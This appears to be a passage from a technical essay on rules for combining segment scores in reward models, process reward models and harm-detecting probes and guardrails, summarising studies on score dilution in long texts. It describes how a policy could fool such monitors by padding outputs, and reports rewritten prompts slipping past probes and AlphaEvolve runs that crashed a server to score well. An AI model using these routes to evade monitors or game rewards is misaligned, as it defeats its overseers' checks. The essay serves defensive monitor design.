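| Mean | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Noisy-or | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Linear softmax | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.15 | −0.01 | −0.18 |
| Exponential softmax | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Attention, equal weights so far | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

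If the output is faulty, the mean raises all four scores equally, including those of clean segments. The maximum raises only the highest score, so a second faulty segment at 0.3 gets no correction. The linear softmax raises the two higher scores and lowers the two lower ones, which separates suspicious segments from harmless ones. If the output is clean, the linear softmax moves every score towards H/2. This raises the lowest scores a little at first, but H falls with the highest scores, so all the scores eventually approach zero.

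The rules also differ in the loss they assign to a scorer that is already right. Suppose only the first segment is faulty and the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The maximum, the noisy-or and the linear softmax all give H = 1, so the loss is zero. The mean gives 0.25 and the exponential softmax 0.48, and with 40 segments these fall to 0.025 and 0.065. Under these two rules, the scorer can still reduce its loss on the faulty output by raising the scores of clean segments.

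Clean outputs limit this error because they contain similar segments, and training lowers the scores of those segments. A scorer trained with the mean can therefore still learn something useful, but its scores partly reflect how often a kind of segment appears in faulty outputs. For example, a correct paragraph introducing drug doses could get a high harm score because such paragraphs often appear alongside dosing errors.

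### Results from sound recordings

Wang and colleagues tested their analysis on recordings of traffic and warning sounds. They trained the same neural network with each of the five rules on about 50,000 ten-second recordings, labelled only with the kinds of sound they contained. The network scored ten frames per second for each of 17 kinds of sound. In the 488 test recordings, people had also marked when each sound occurred.

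The table shows F1, which combines precision and recall, for recognising which sounds a recording contained and for locating them to the second. The error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra detections divided by the number of sound events actually present, so it can exceed 100%.

| Rule | F1, whole recording | F1, location | Precision, location | Recall, location | Error rate, location |
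|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 45.3 | 35.4 | 49.0 | 27.7 | 84.7% |
| Mean | 50.0 | 41.3 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 105.9% |
| Linear softmax | 49.5 | 43.7 | 45.6 | 42.0 | 84.3% |
| Exponential softmax | 48.5 | 42.8 | 38.2 | 48.6 | 100.6% |
| Attention | 49.2 | 40.1 | 36.8 | 44.2 | 102.5% |

Consistent with the gradients, the maximum missed almost three quarters of the sounds, while nearly two thirds of the mean's detections were false. Yet the mean had the best F1 for whole recordings, so a developer who checks a scorer only against whole-output labels could choose one that is poor at locating faults.

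The linear softmax had a less clear advantage in a second experiment, where the researchers trained a larger network on two million recordings and tested it on the same task. The linear softmax still had the lowest error rate for location, at 78.9% compared with 101.8% for the mean, but the mean had a slightly higher F1, at 46.8 compared with 45.4. The better rule therefore depends on how much false detections matter.

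In theory, the noisy-or fits the standard assumption best, but it failed badly in a separate study by the same researchers, *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (2018). They trained speech recognisers on recorded talks, using labels that listed which of 39 speech sounds occurred in each utterance but not their order or timing. The error rate was 40.7% with the maximum and 91.5% with the noisy-or.

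One cause is that many small scores can produce a high combined score. In one utterance of 130 frames, the noisy-or network scored a sound that was present at about 0.02 in every frame. The combined score was 1 − 0.98¹³⁰, or about 0.93, so the loss was already small and raising any single frame's score would have reduced it little. Guide A's noisy-or of 0.985 likewise came from 40 paragraphs with harm scores of only 0.1 each. A scorer that gave these scores to a faulty guide would learn almost nothing about which paragraph was faulty.

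The noisy-or also penalises false alarms that span several frames too heavily. In one example, a false alarm lasted seven frames, each with a score above 0.999. The loss would have been at least 48 under the noisy-or, compared with about 15.5 under the maximum. The noisy-or treats the frames as seven independent errors, although neighbouring frames share most of their evidence, as neighbouring paragraphs or reasoning steps often do.

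### High scores that attention leaves in place

Attention appears to remove the need to choose a rule, because training can learn which instances matter. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) proposes it as a flexible replacement for the maximum and the mean. The model turns each instance into a vector, and a small network computes the instance's weight from that vector. The model then classifies the weighted average of the vectors. The paper suggests using the weights to find the instances responsible for a positive label, for example to show a doctor the suspicious part of a tissue image.

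The version that Wang and colleagues tested averages the instance scores instead of vectors. Training can then change H in two ways, by changing the scores or by changing the weights. If the unnormalised weights are wᵢ, the effect of a weight is

∂H/∂wᵢ = (hᵢ − H) / Σwⱼ

Increasing an instance's weight raises H if the instance scores above H and lowers H if it scores below. In a faulty output, training has to raise H, so it moves weight towards high-scoring instances, as it should. In a clean output, training has to lower H, so it moves weight towards low-scoring instances.

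The same four segments could also come from a clean output. With equal weights, H is 0.30. Changing the weights to 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80 lowers H to 0.145 without changing any segment score. The segment that wrongly scored 0.6 now has a weight of only 0.05, so training corrects it much more weakly than with equal weights. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in a recording with bicycle noise but no bus. The attention network correctly predicted no bus for the recording, but it put most of its weight on frames with low bus scores and left high scores elsewhere. They report that such false positives were common in the data.

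If a harm detector for text learned in the same way, it could classify whole outputs accurately while still giving some harmless paragraphs high harm scores. A developer who later replaced the learned weights with a maximum would reject many harmless outputs. The policy might also learn to add bland paragraphs that receive much of the weight, leaving less for a harmful one. Both possibilities are inferences from the arithmetic and the sound experiments, which did not involve reward models.

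Reward models trained on comparisons could have a similar problem. Training can lower the reward of a rejected response by moving weight to its lower-scoring sentences instead of correcting a sentence score that is too high. The sentence-level reward model described earlier learns its attention weights from comparisons, so its individual sentence scores would need a separate check.

### Learning how far to move from the mean to the maximum

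In *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection*, McFee, Salamon and Bello (2018) use a softmax-weighted mean in which training adjusts only the parameter β, which sets how far the rule moves from the mean towards the maximum of the harm scores. If β is positive, a higher-scoring segment always gets at least as much weight as a lower-scoring one, so training cannot shift the weight to low scores as it can with free attention.

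The largest weight that one of n instances can get is

e^β / (e^β + n − 1)

If one of 40 segments scores 1 and the rest score 0, an exponential softmax with β = 1 gives that segment only 6.5% of the weight, so the softmax is close to a plain mean on long outputs. Giving that segment half the weight requires β = ln(n − 1), where n is the number of segments. This is about 3.7 for 40 segments and 6.0 for 400.

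McFee and colleagues learned a separate β for each kind of sound and compared the results with those of fixed rules. One dataset contained ten-second artificial city recordings in which no single sound lasted more than three seconds. The other contained ten-second music excerpts in which most instruments played either throughout or not at all. The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 1, for recognising sounds and for locating them.

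| Training rule | City, whole clip | City, location | Music, whole clip | Music, location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.742 | 0.463 | 0.650 | 0.437 |
| Mean | 0.543 | 0.408 | 0.550 | 0.655 |
| Exponential softmax | 0.630 | 0.492 | 0.577 | 0.662 |
| Learned β | 0.757 | 0.504 | 0.653 | 0.528 |
| Learned β, at most ln(n − 1) | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.625 | 0.609 |
| Labels with exact times | 0.762 | 0.551 | 0.575 | 0.675 |

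The maximum was better than the mean at locating the short city sounds, but the mean was much better on the music. On a third dataset, the method learned a high β for short sounds such as screams and a low one for long sounds such as passing buses. By analogy, a rule close to the mean may suit faults that run through a whole answer, such as vague writing, and a rule close to the maximum may suit a fault in one place, such as a dangerous dose.

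With no limit on β, the method had the highest whole-clip F1 of the trained rules on both datasets, but it was not the best at locating sounds on either. Capping β improved location on both. Training on whole-clip labels does not reward a model for finding the rest of a sound once it has found one clear part. McFee and colleagues recommend penalizing large values of β and using a small set of recordings with exact sound times to choose the strength of the penalty. For a reward model, this would mean labelling the segments of a few outputs even when most of the training data has only whole-output labels.

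### Learning from what is missing

Some models learn to label an output faulty when it lacks something that clean outputs usually contain. This violates the standard assumption that an output is faulty only if it contains a faulty segment. Raff and Holt designed a test to detect such models.

In Raff and Holt's training data, every positive bag contained one to four truly positive instances, and every negative bag contained a marker that was very easy to recognise but had no real connection with the label. A model could therefore learn the correct rule, to look for positive instances, or an easier wrong one, to call a bag positive if it had no marker. In the test data, they put the marker in the positive bags instead. This should not affect a model that learned the correct rule.

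They measured performance with AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive bag above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing, and 0 means the model ranks every pair in the wrong order.

| Model | AUC in training | AUC in the test |
|---|---|---|
| mi-Net (maximum of instance scores) | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| CausalMIL | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| MI-Net (combines instance vectors) | 1.000 | 0.000 |
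| Attention model by Ilse and colleagues | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| TransMIL | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| GNN-MIL | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Hopfield | 0.495 | 0.488 |

Of the five prominent models that Raff and Holt set out to examine, four learned the wrong rule perfectly and the fifth, Hopfield, hardly learned at all. In the models that failed, the final classification combines information from all the instances, so it can treat a missing marker as evidence. mi-Net instead uses the maximum instance score, which adding a harmless instance cannot lower.

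Attackers have exploited this kind of weakness in antivirus software by adding harmless content to malicious files. A harm detector for text could have the same weakness. If most clean medical answers in its training data advise readers to see a doctor, it might learn to treat the absence of this advice as a sign of harm. A policy could then lower an answer's harm score by adding the advice and leaving a dangerous dose unchanged. Taking the maximum of the segment scores would not fully prevent this if the scorer reads each segment in context, because the added advice could lower the score of the segment that gives the dose.

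Passing the test doesn't prove that a model is sound. SIL, an older method that deliberately ignores the standard assumption, also passed, with an AUC of 0.998. And mi-Net's AUC fell to 0 on a harder test in which a bag was positive only if it contained two different kinds of instance.

### Finding the first wrong step from the final answer

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies multiple instance learning to PRMs. The aim is to locate errors in mathematical solutions using only labels for the final answers, without paying people to check each step or sampling many continuations from it.

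Their instances are prefixes of a solution. The first contains the question and step 1, the second adds step 2, and so on. A prefix is positive if it contains an error, so once one prefix is positive, all later ones are too. If the first error in a four-step solution is in step 3, the true labels are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The label of the whole solution is the maximum of these, as the standard assumption requires.

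The maximum nevertheless failed as a training rule. The last prefix contains the complete solution, so a model can predict the label from this prefix alone and give all the others a score of zero. Jia and colleagues observed this, with the average score staying near zero until the end of an incorrect solution and then rising sharply. The model's ability to locate errors first improved during training and then collapsed as the PRM turned into an outcome reward model.

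They replaced the maximum with the softmax-weighted mean, which they call a softmax-weighted sum. Its temperature τ is 1/β, so the result is close to the maximum when τ is low and close to the unweighted mean when τ is high. The next table shows the loss under three sets of scores for an incorrect solution whose first error is in step 3.

| Scores for the four prefixes | Maximum | τ = 0.2 | τ = 1 |
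|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.31 |
| Last prefix only: 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.74 |
| Every prefix: 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum does not distinguish among these. A higher temperature increases the training pressure to detect the error before the last prefix, but also the pressure to mark correct early steps as wrong. Only solutions with correct answers can counteract the second pressure, because similar early steps appear in them with a clean label.

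### What the consistency theorem guarantees

Jia and colleagues prove that only the true labels minimize the expected loss, except for differences on instances with zero probability, if the temperature is low enough and the number of instances per bag is limited. They also prove that if the expected loss of a sequence of scorers approaches its minimum, the scores converge in probability to the true labels.

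The proof needs an assumption about clean instances. For any set S of clean instances that can occur,

P(a bag is positive and contains a member of S) / P(a bag is negative and contains a member of S) ≤ M

for some fixed number M. In other words, no correct prefix may appear almost exclusively in incorrect solutions. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and always starts with the same correct step. The ratio for this step is 999. If the model never solves the problem, the ratio has no upper limit and the assumption fails. The final answers then give no evidence that the first step was right.

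A low temperature helps because a clean instance in a faulty bag gets very little weight once a faulty instance in that bag has a high score. Raising the clean instance's score slightly therefore barely reduces the loss on faulty bags, but it increases the loss on clean bags.

The theorem concerns the best possible scorer under unlimited data, so it does not guarantee that training will find that scorer. It also does not establish how low the temperature must be in practice. Very low temperatures have the same problem as the maximum, since almost all of the correction goes to one prefix.

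Training has another difficulty because the weights depend on the scores. If p̂ is the combined score and pᵢ the score of prefix i, the full derivative is

∂p̂/∂pᵢ = (wᵢ/τ)(τ + pᵢ − p̂)

For scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at τ = 0.2, the derivatives of the combined score are about 1.08, 0.01, −0.04 and −0.05. In an incorrect solution, training would mostly raise the score that is already highest, even if the scorer had picked the wrong prefix early in training. Jia and colleagues therefore treat the weights as constants when they calculate each update. The derivatives then equal the weights, 0.69, 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06, so if all the prefixes in a solution are wrong, every score moves in the right direction. In a controlled comparison, this change raised the average F1 for locating errors from 62.5 to 64.3.

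### How well it located errors

For their main experiments, Jia and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd, a set of 445,000 solutions, and kept only the labels for the final answers. They tested on ProcessBench, where people have marked the first error, if any, in each solution. The benchmark's F1 score combines the share of faulty solutions in which the model finds the first error with the share of correct solutions in which it finds none. The table gives the average F1 over four sets of problems for PRMs built on two language models.

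| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted sum, τ = 1 | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| PQM | 30.2 | 38.1 |
| ImplicitPRM | 30.9 | 32.5 |
| OmegaPRM | 25.3 | 30.8 |
| SCAN | 25.9 | 29.1 |
| MathShepherd | 21.8 | 27.8 |

ImplicitPRM also learns only from final answers, but it scores a solution by summing over the steps. The other four alternatives learn from sampled continuations. The softmax-weighted sum had the best average with both language models, although the researchers chose its temperature using one of the four test sets.

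The averages hide large differences between easy and hard problems. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the method scored 65.7 on GSM8K but only 19.9 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. ImplicitPRM scored 25.1 on Omni-MATH. The method found the first error in 11.3% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions. Such a PRM would miss most of the errors that matter on hard problems, whatever rule combined its scores.

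Raising the temperature improved results on the two hardest sets but made them worse on GSM8K. The best temperature was 1 for the main training data, 0.2 for a set of solutions that people had checked, and 0.03 for questions from 14 subjects including law and health. In the 14-subject experiment, the method reached an F1 of 46.0, compared with 49.5 for a PRM trained on labels for every step.

The experiment with human-checked solutions used a different language model, Qwen3-4B, and labelled a solution as faulty if it contained any error. The softmax-weighted sum outperformed the mean, attention and two other rules, and did nearly as well as training on step labels. Its average F1 was 64.3, far above the 40.2 in the main experiment. One possible reason for the gap is that some solutions with errors still reach the right answer. But when the researchers replaced 20% of the correct solutions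 with faulty ones labelled as correct, F1 fell only to 62.0. Such mislabelling may therefore explain only a small part of the gap, and the different language model and data could explain more.

Jia and colleagues did not use their PRM in reinforcement learning, and most of their solutions had at most a few dozen steps. Their tests therefore do not show how the scorer would perform against a policy that learns to exploit it, or on outputs with hundreds of segments.

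### Segment rewards learned through an average

Human comparisons of ordinary responses do not fit the standard assumption well, because people may reject a response that contains no specific fault. Yin and colleagues illustrate their choice of the mean with examples from their data. In one example, about which trees live longest, the preferred response names the bristlecone pine and gives its age, while the rejected one only lists factors that affect a tree's lifespan.

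This example is also compatible with a maximum, since one informative sentence makes most of the difference. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, makes this argument for short prompts that steer a classifier, where one key token can be worth more than several mediocre ones. Its smooth version of the maximum is proportional to

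τ ln Σexp(rᵢ/τ)

where r₁ to rₙ are the token rewards. The paper presents this rule as a way to reduce the sum's bias towards length, but some bias remains. If all n rewards equal r, the formula gives r + τ ln n, which still grows with length, though slowly. The corresponding smooth minimum gives r − τ ln n and so favours shorter texts.

When segment scores are averaged, each comparison raises the scores of all segments in the preferred response equally and lowers those in the rejected response equally. If P is the probability the model already gives to the person's choice, the correction for each segment is proportional to (1 − P)/n, where n is the number of segments in the response. The scorer learns to distinguish segments only because similar ones appear in many responses, some preferred and some rejected.

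The mean also makes it hard to learn a consistent score for a severe fault. Suppose two responses are equal except that one contains a dangerous dose, and people reject that one 90% of the time, whatever its length. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two combined rewards must then differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. The dose segment therefore has to score 8.8 below its counterpart when each response has four segments, and 88 below when each has 40. If the scorer learns the difference of 8.8 from four-segment responses, it predicts that people will reject the dangerous 40-segment response only 55% of the time.

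Yin and colleagues tested whether a scorer has to learn from segments. They trained Phi-3-mini, a small language model, with different rewards and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to those of a reference model, after adjusting for length. They did not compare the mean with other rules.

| Reward during training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.9% |
| Whole-response scorer, one reward at the end | 27.1% |
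| Segment scorer, one averaged reward at the end | 27.2% |
| Segment scorer, a reward for each segment | 31.1% |
| Whole-response scorer, a reward for each segment | 14.4% |

When Yin and colleagues scored segments with a scorer trained only on complete responses, the resulting policy was worse than the original model. Their segment scorer was trained on the same whole-response comparisons, but averaging its scores into one response score during training made the segment scores usable. In one example, it gave consistently low rewards to the repeated sentences in an answer about earthquakes. The researchers did not check the scores against human labels for individual segments, so the win rates do not show how reliably the scorer would find a single dangerous sentence.

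## Detecting one harmful segment in a long output

Research on harm detectors provides the most direct measurements of dilution. Many of these detectors are activation probes. A language model internally represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that turns these numbers into a harm score for each token, combines the token scores, and flags the text if the result is above a threshold. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activations by a fixed set of learned weights. Developers usually train probes on labels for whole texts, which is another case of multiple instance learning.

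Probes need very little extra computation because the language model has already computed the activations. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that their probes needed about a millionth of the computation of separate language-model monitors with similar accuracy.

These probes are not reward models. They give each token a score, which can be any number, and a higher score means more harm. Many of the studies examine user inputs rather than model outputs. But the combining rules are the same, and the studies measure how each performs as texts get longer.

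### Results on short texts

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical or investment advice, where a model's response could have serious consequences. They compared the mean, the maximum, the last token's score, a softmax-weighted mean, attention and a new rule called the maximum of rolling means. The new rule moves a short window (40 tokens in their study) through the text one token at a time, averages the scores at each position, and takes the highest average.

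Attention, the softmax-weighted mean and the mean did best on six test datasets, and the last token did worst. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means came close to the best rules on only one set of medical dialogues. The researchers suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, which favours rules that use every token.

The attention probe's average AUC was 0.916, but it caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes ones. The best language-model monitor caught 55%. In informal tests, placing a high-stakes request in a low-stakes context sometimes lowered the attention probe's score.

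Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the last token, the mean and attention as rules for detecting deception, high stakes and sycophancy, and found that the best rule depended on the behaviour and the data. They also found that formatting tokens, which are identical in every conversation, dilute the signal. These made up 53% of the tokens in one high-stakes training example, so Bajwa and Poesio left them out before combining the rest.

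### From short prompts to very long ones

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well probes work when texts become much longer. The probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained most of them only on short prompts and conversations. They also set the thresholds on short data, counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a miss.

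The researchers then tested the probes on long prompts. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code, while the harmful ones combined a short harmful request with a large amount of ordinary code. For each design, the researchers trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on the validation data.

| Rule | Missed, short | Missed, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
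|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Maximum | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Maximum, scorer trained with attention | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Maximum of 10-token window averages | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

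Every rule in the table except the plain mean uses several heads, each a separate set of learned weights, and adds up their results.

The mean and attention probes had few false alarms on long prompts because they flagged almost nothing. (The results contradict one passage in the paper, which says that attention overtriggers on long contexts.) A developer who monitored only false alarms would have thought both probes were working well.

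Attention fails on long prompts because its weights have to add up to 1. Suppose a harmful request has 40 tokens, and each gets 100 times the weight of an ordinary token. The request receives 81% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.4% in a prompt of 900,000.

The maximum avoids this dilution, but a long harmless prompt has many more tokens that could score high by mistake. Training with attention may also have left some token scores wrongly high, as it did in the sound experiments, and after the switch to the maximum, one of them could raise the score of the whole prompt. The 44% false alarm rate is consistent with this explanation, but Kramár and colleagues did not test it.

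The rule used in training matters too. A scorer trained with 10-token windows but tested with the plain maximum missed 1.7% of the long harmful prompts and flagged 1.9% of the long harmless ones. The researchers preferred windows in testing as well, because results with the plain maximum varied much more between training runs.

Attention also worked well after training on long prompts, so it can learn to give a harmful request enough weight. But using long prompts made training 22 times as expensive, partly because their activations did not fit in the processors' memory.

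The exact error rates depend on the threshold. In an earlier version of the analysis, which gave misses a fifth of the weight, the window rule missed 10.0% of the long harmful prompts and flagged 0.4% of the harmless ones. The mean missed all of the harmful prompts.

### Why short windows help

A simple model shows why the window rule works at both lengths. Suppose the scores of harmless tokens are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A harmful passage has 40 tokens, whose scores have mean 2 and the same standard deviation. One text has 1,000 tokens and another has 900,000.

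When scores are averaged, the passage raises the short text's score by 40 × 2/1,000, or 0.08. With a threshold of 0.04, the probe misses about 10% of harmful short texts and flags about 10% of harmless ones. In the long text, the same passage raises the mean by 0.00009, so the probe misses every harmful long text.

When the probe uses the maximum segment score, a threshold of 3.7 gives similar error rates on short texts, missing about 15% of harmful texts and flagging about 10% of harmless ones. But a harmless text of 900,000 tokens contains about 97 tokens that score above this threshold by chance, so the probe flags nearly every long text.

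The window rule averages locally and then takes the maximum:

1. Averaging ten tokens reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 1/√10, or 0.32.
2. A window that lies entirely inside the harmful passage still has an expected average of 2, however long the rest of the text is.
3. With a threshold of 1.8, a harmless window has a chance of about six in a billion of being flagged. Even with 900,000 windows, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.6%.
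4. The passage contains four windows that do not overlap. Each falls below 1.8 with a probability of 26%, so the chance that all four do is 0.5%. The probe therefore misses at most 0.5% of harmful texts.

The same threshold works for both texts. The false alarm rate still grows with length, but it starts so low that even 900,000 tokens do not raise it much.

The best width depends on the length of the passage. Let the passage have m tokens that each score D above normal on average, let s be the standard deviation of the noise, and let the window have w tokens. For the window that covers as much of the passage as possible, the ratio of signal to noise is

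D√w / s if w ≤ m, and Dm / (s√w) if w > m

Widening the window helps until it is as wide as the harmful passage. Further tokens are harmless and dilute the signal. The table gives the ratio for D = 2 and s = 1.

| Window | 5-token passage | 40-token passage | 400-token passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 tokens | 3.2 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 40 tokens | 1.6 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| 400 tokens | 0.5 | 4.0 | 40 |
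| Whole text (900,000 tokens) | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.8 |

Among 900,000 harmless tokens, the highest score is typically about 4.8 standard deviations above the mean, and for short windows the highest average is nearly as extreme. A harmful passage therefore stands out if its ratio is well above 5. At this signal strength, no window width reliably finds a five-token passage. A wrong dose may be only a few tokens long, so to detect one, the scorer would have to give those tokens much higher scores, or also give high scores to the tokens that follow.

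Later studies use similar widths. For example, *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) applies 16-token windows to a user's prompt and the model's response together.

### When harmless passages score high

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. But a harmless paragraph about viruses may contain many terms that also appear in dangerous requests, which can raise its window averages.

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce such false alarms in conversations about biology and chemistry. During training, their method averages token scores in 16-token windows and then takes the mean of the eight highest window averages. In harmless conversations, it also penalises large differences among the window scores, which makes the scorer less likely to react sharply to single terms. The researchers did not apply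 this penalty to harmful conversations because evidence of harm may appear in several separate places. Applying it to all conversations gave worse results.

For their main comparisons, He and colleagues use a version of AUC that covers only false alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. The table shows this measure, in percent, for probes on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training rule | Biology | Biology, with penalty | Chemistry | Chemistry, with penalty |
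|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest window average | 56.5 | 57.4 | 70.1 | 72.5 |
| Softmax weighting of windows | 65.4 | 69.0 | 78.9 | 79.3 |
| Mean of the eight highest windows | 78.8 | 82.2 | 81.0 | 81.7 |

The full method scored 16.8 points higher on this measure in biology than softmax weighting alone. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 35.6 percentage points more of the harmful conversations. Eight windows worked better than four or sixteen. The researchers suggest that sixteen brought in too many uninformative windows, causing dilution on a smaller scale.

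Most of the full method's advantage over the highest-window rule in the biology average comes from one of the two test sets, a collection of biology conversations that the researchers assembled themselves. On that set, the full method scored 68.3 and the highest-window rule 19.6. On the other, the scores were 96.0 and 93.4.

The top-eight rule also doesn't require eight separate pieces of evidence, which weakens the explanation that several windows have to agree. A new window starts at every token, so one extreme token can appear in 16 overlapping windows and raise all of the top eight. Eight adjacent windows cover only 23 tokens. The rule may still help by spreading the training correction over more tokens. Once trained, the probe uses a running average of the window scores instead of the top eight, with a weight of 10% on the newest window.

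On McKenzie and colleagues' test sets, the full method beat softmax weighting by about one point or less, and it did not always beat the simpler rules. Those texts average about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 in the biology and chemistry data. The researchers think both the shorter texts and the vaguer definition of "high-stakes" contributed to these results.

### Detectors that read the whole text

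Dilution also affects detectors that have no explicit rule for combining scores. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guardrails, which are language models trained to classify a prompt or response as safe or unsafe. They placed unsafe passages in harmless text from Wikipedia. As the total length increased from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of unsafe texts that the guardrails caught fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. Their accuracy on safe texts fell by only 1.3 percentage points on average.

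To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, Chen and colleagues also repeated each unsafe passage until it filled the whole text. Detection then fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. Length therefore causes some of the loss, but dilution appears to cause more. Model responses showed the same pattern as prompts. The guardrails caught 83.5% of unsafe responses when the unsafe passage made up at least half of the words, but only 33.6% when it made up less than 0.5%.

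Chen and colleagues traced the loss to the guardrails' internal attention. As the surrounding text grew, the share of attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five in the six guardrails they examined. Splitting the text into chunks, with settings based on text length, improved these guardrails' average results by 22% over five benchmarks.

Scoring small pieces separately works only if the scorer rarely flags harmless ones. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) asked language models to find toxic or hateful sentences. When the models read many sentences at once, they missed more of the harmful ones as the text grew. When Llama-3-8B judged comments one at a time, it caught 98% of the toxic ones but also flagged about 30% of the non-toxic ones. At that rate, if errors are independent, a rule that rejects any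 text with a flagged sentence would reject about 97% of harmless ten-sentence texts.

The maximum can also help detect faults in model responses. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares detectors for hallucinations, which are false or unsupported claims. Taking the maximum of each token feature outperformed taking the mean in all 12 combinations of model and question set, but only by 1.5 to 2.1 AUC points on average. In two further tests on LongFact++, a set of long-form answers, the maximum was 2.4 points better in one and no better in the other. These gains are much smaller than in the Gemini tests, where the harmful request was a tiny part of the text.

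### Using a detector's score as a reward

A threshold chosen on short outputs can fail when a policy starts writing longer ones. A detector that averages segment scores will miss more harmful outputs, while one that takes the maximum will reject more harmless ones. To check for this, a developer can place harmful segments of known length in outputs as long as those the policy will write, then measure misses and false alarms separately at each length.

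Best-of-N and GRPO compare outputs without a threshold, so a shift that affects all of them equally doesn't affect the comparison. But outputs for the same prompt often differ in length, so padding still dilutes the penalty when scores are averaged, and taking the maximum still penalises longer outputs. In the simple model above, the highest token score in a harmless text rises from about 3.2 at 1,000 tokens to 4.8 at 900,000. If scores are first averaged over 10-token windows, the highest window average rises only from about 1.0 to 1.5, so length has less influence on the reward.

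*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probe scores as reinforcement learning rewards to reduce hallucinations. A policy trained on these rewards can learn to exploit the probe's errors.

Kramár and colleagues had related problems with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps those with the best scores. When they used it to design probes, performance improved less on new test data than on validation data, partly because the search had selected probes that scored well by chance. When they used it to generate test prompts for the detector, some early runs evolved ways to crash the server, because the scoring program counted a missing response as a success.

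Short windows solved the problem of length in the Gemini tests, but they gave little protection against prompts rewritten to avoid detection. The window rule missed 42.5% of short harmful prompts that another model had rewritten this way, compared with 8.6% of ordinary short attacks. Attention missed 43.4% of the rewritten prompts, and the mean missed 47.6%.

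## From the combined reward back to the segments

Best-of-N needs only one number for each output, but training changes the probability of every token the policy wrote. Credit assignment determines how much of the reward each segment receives. Depending on how the reward is divided, the same segment scores can teach a policy to reason more carefully or to write many trivial steps.

### Return, baseline and advantage

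A segment's return is the reward that training credits to it. The baseline estimates the return the policy usually gets, and the advantage is the return minus the baseline. As in GRPO, training makes the text more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A reasoning step with a return of 0.6 therefore becomes less likely if the baseline is 0.7.

The simplest method credits the whole reward to every segment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that reaches its goal after ten actions. All ten become more likely, including any harmful ones that later actions made up for. This method is correct on average over many attempts, but the learning is noisy.

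Separate scores for the segments allow a more precise method. Suppose the reward is the sum of the scores r₁ to rₙ. When the policy writes segment t, it can no longer change the earlier scores, so they say nothing about whether segment t was a good choice. Leaving them out gives the sum-form return:

Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

Many algorithms also multiply later scores by a discount factor below 1, which the examples here leave out.

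Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, apply similar reasoning to the minimum. Let w be the worst step. The steps before it led the policy to write it, and the steps after it do not affect the minimum. The minimum-form return is therefore

Gₜ = min(r₁, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

### One wrong step under different returns

This example is a solution with six steps and an error in step 4. Scores range from −1 to 1 because the scorer that Cheng and colleagues trained gives wrong steps negative scores. The last column assigns every step the minimum score, as GRPO would if the minimum were the reward for the whole output.

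| Step | Score | Sum-form return | Minimum-form return | Minimum credited to every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
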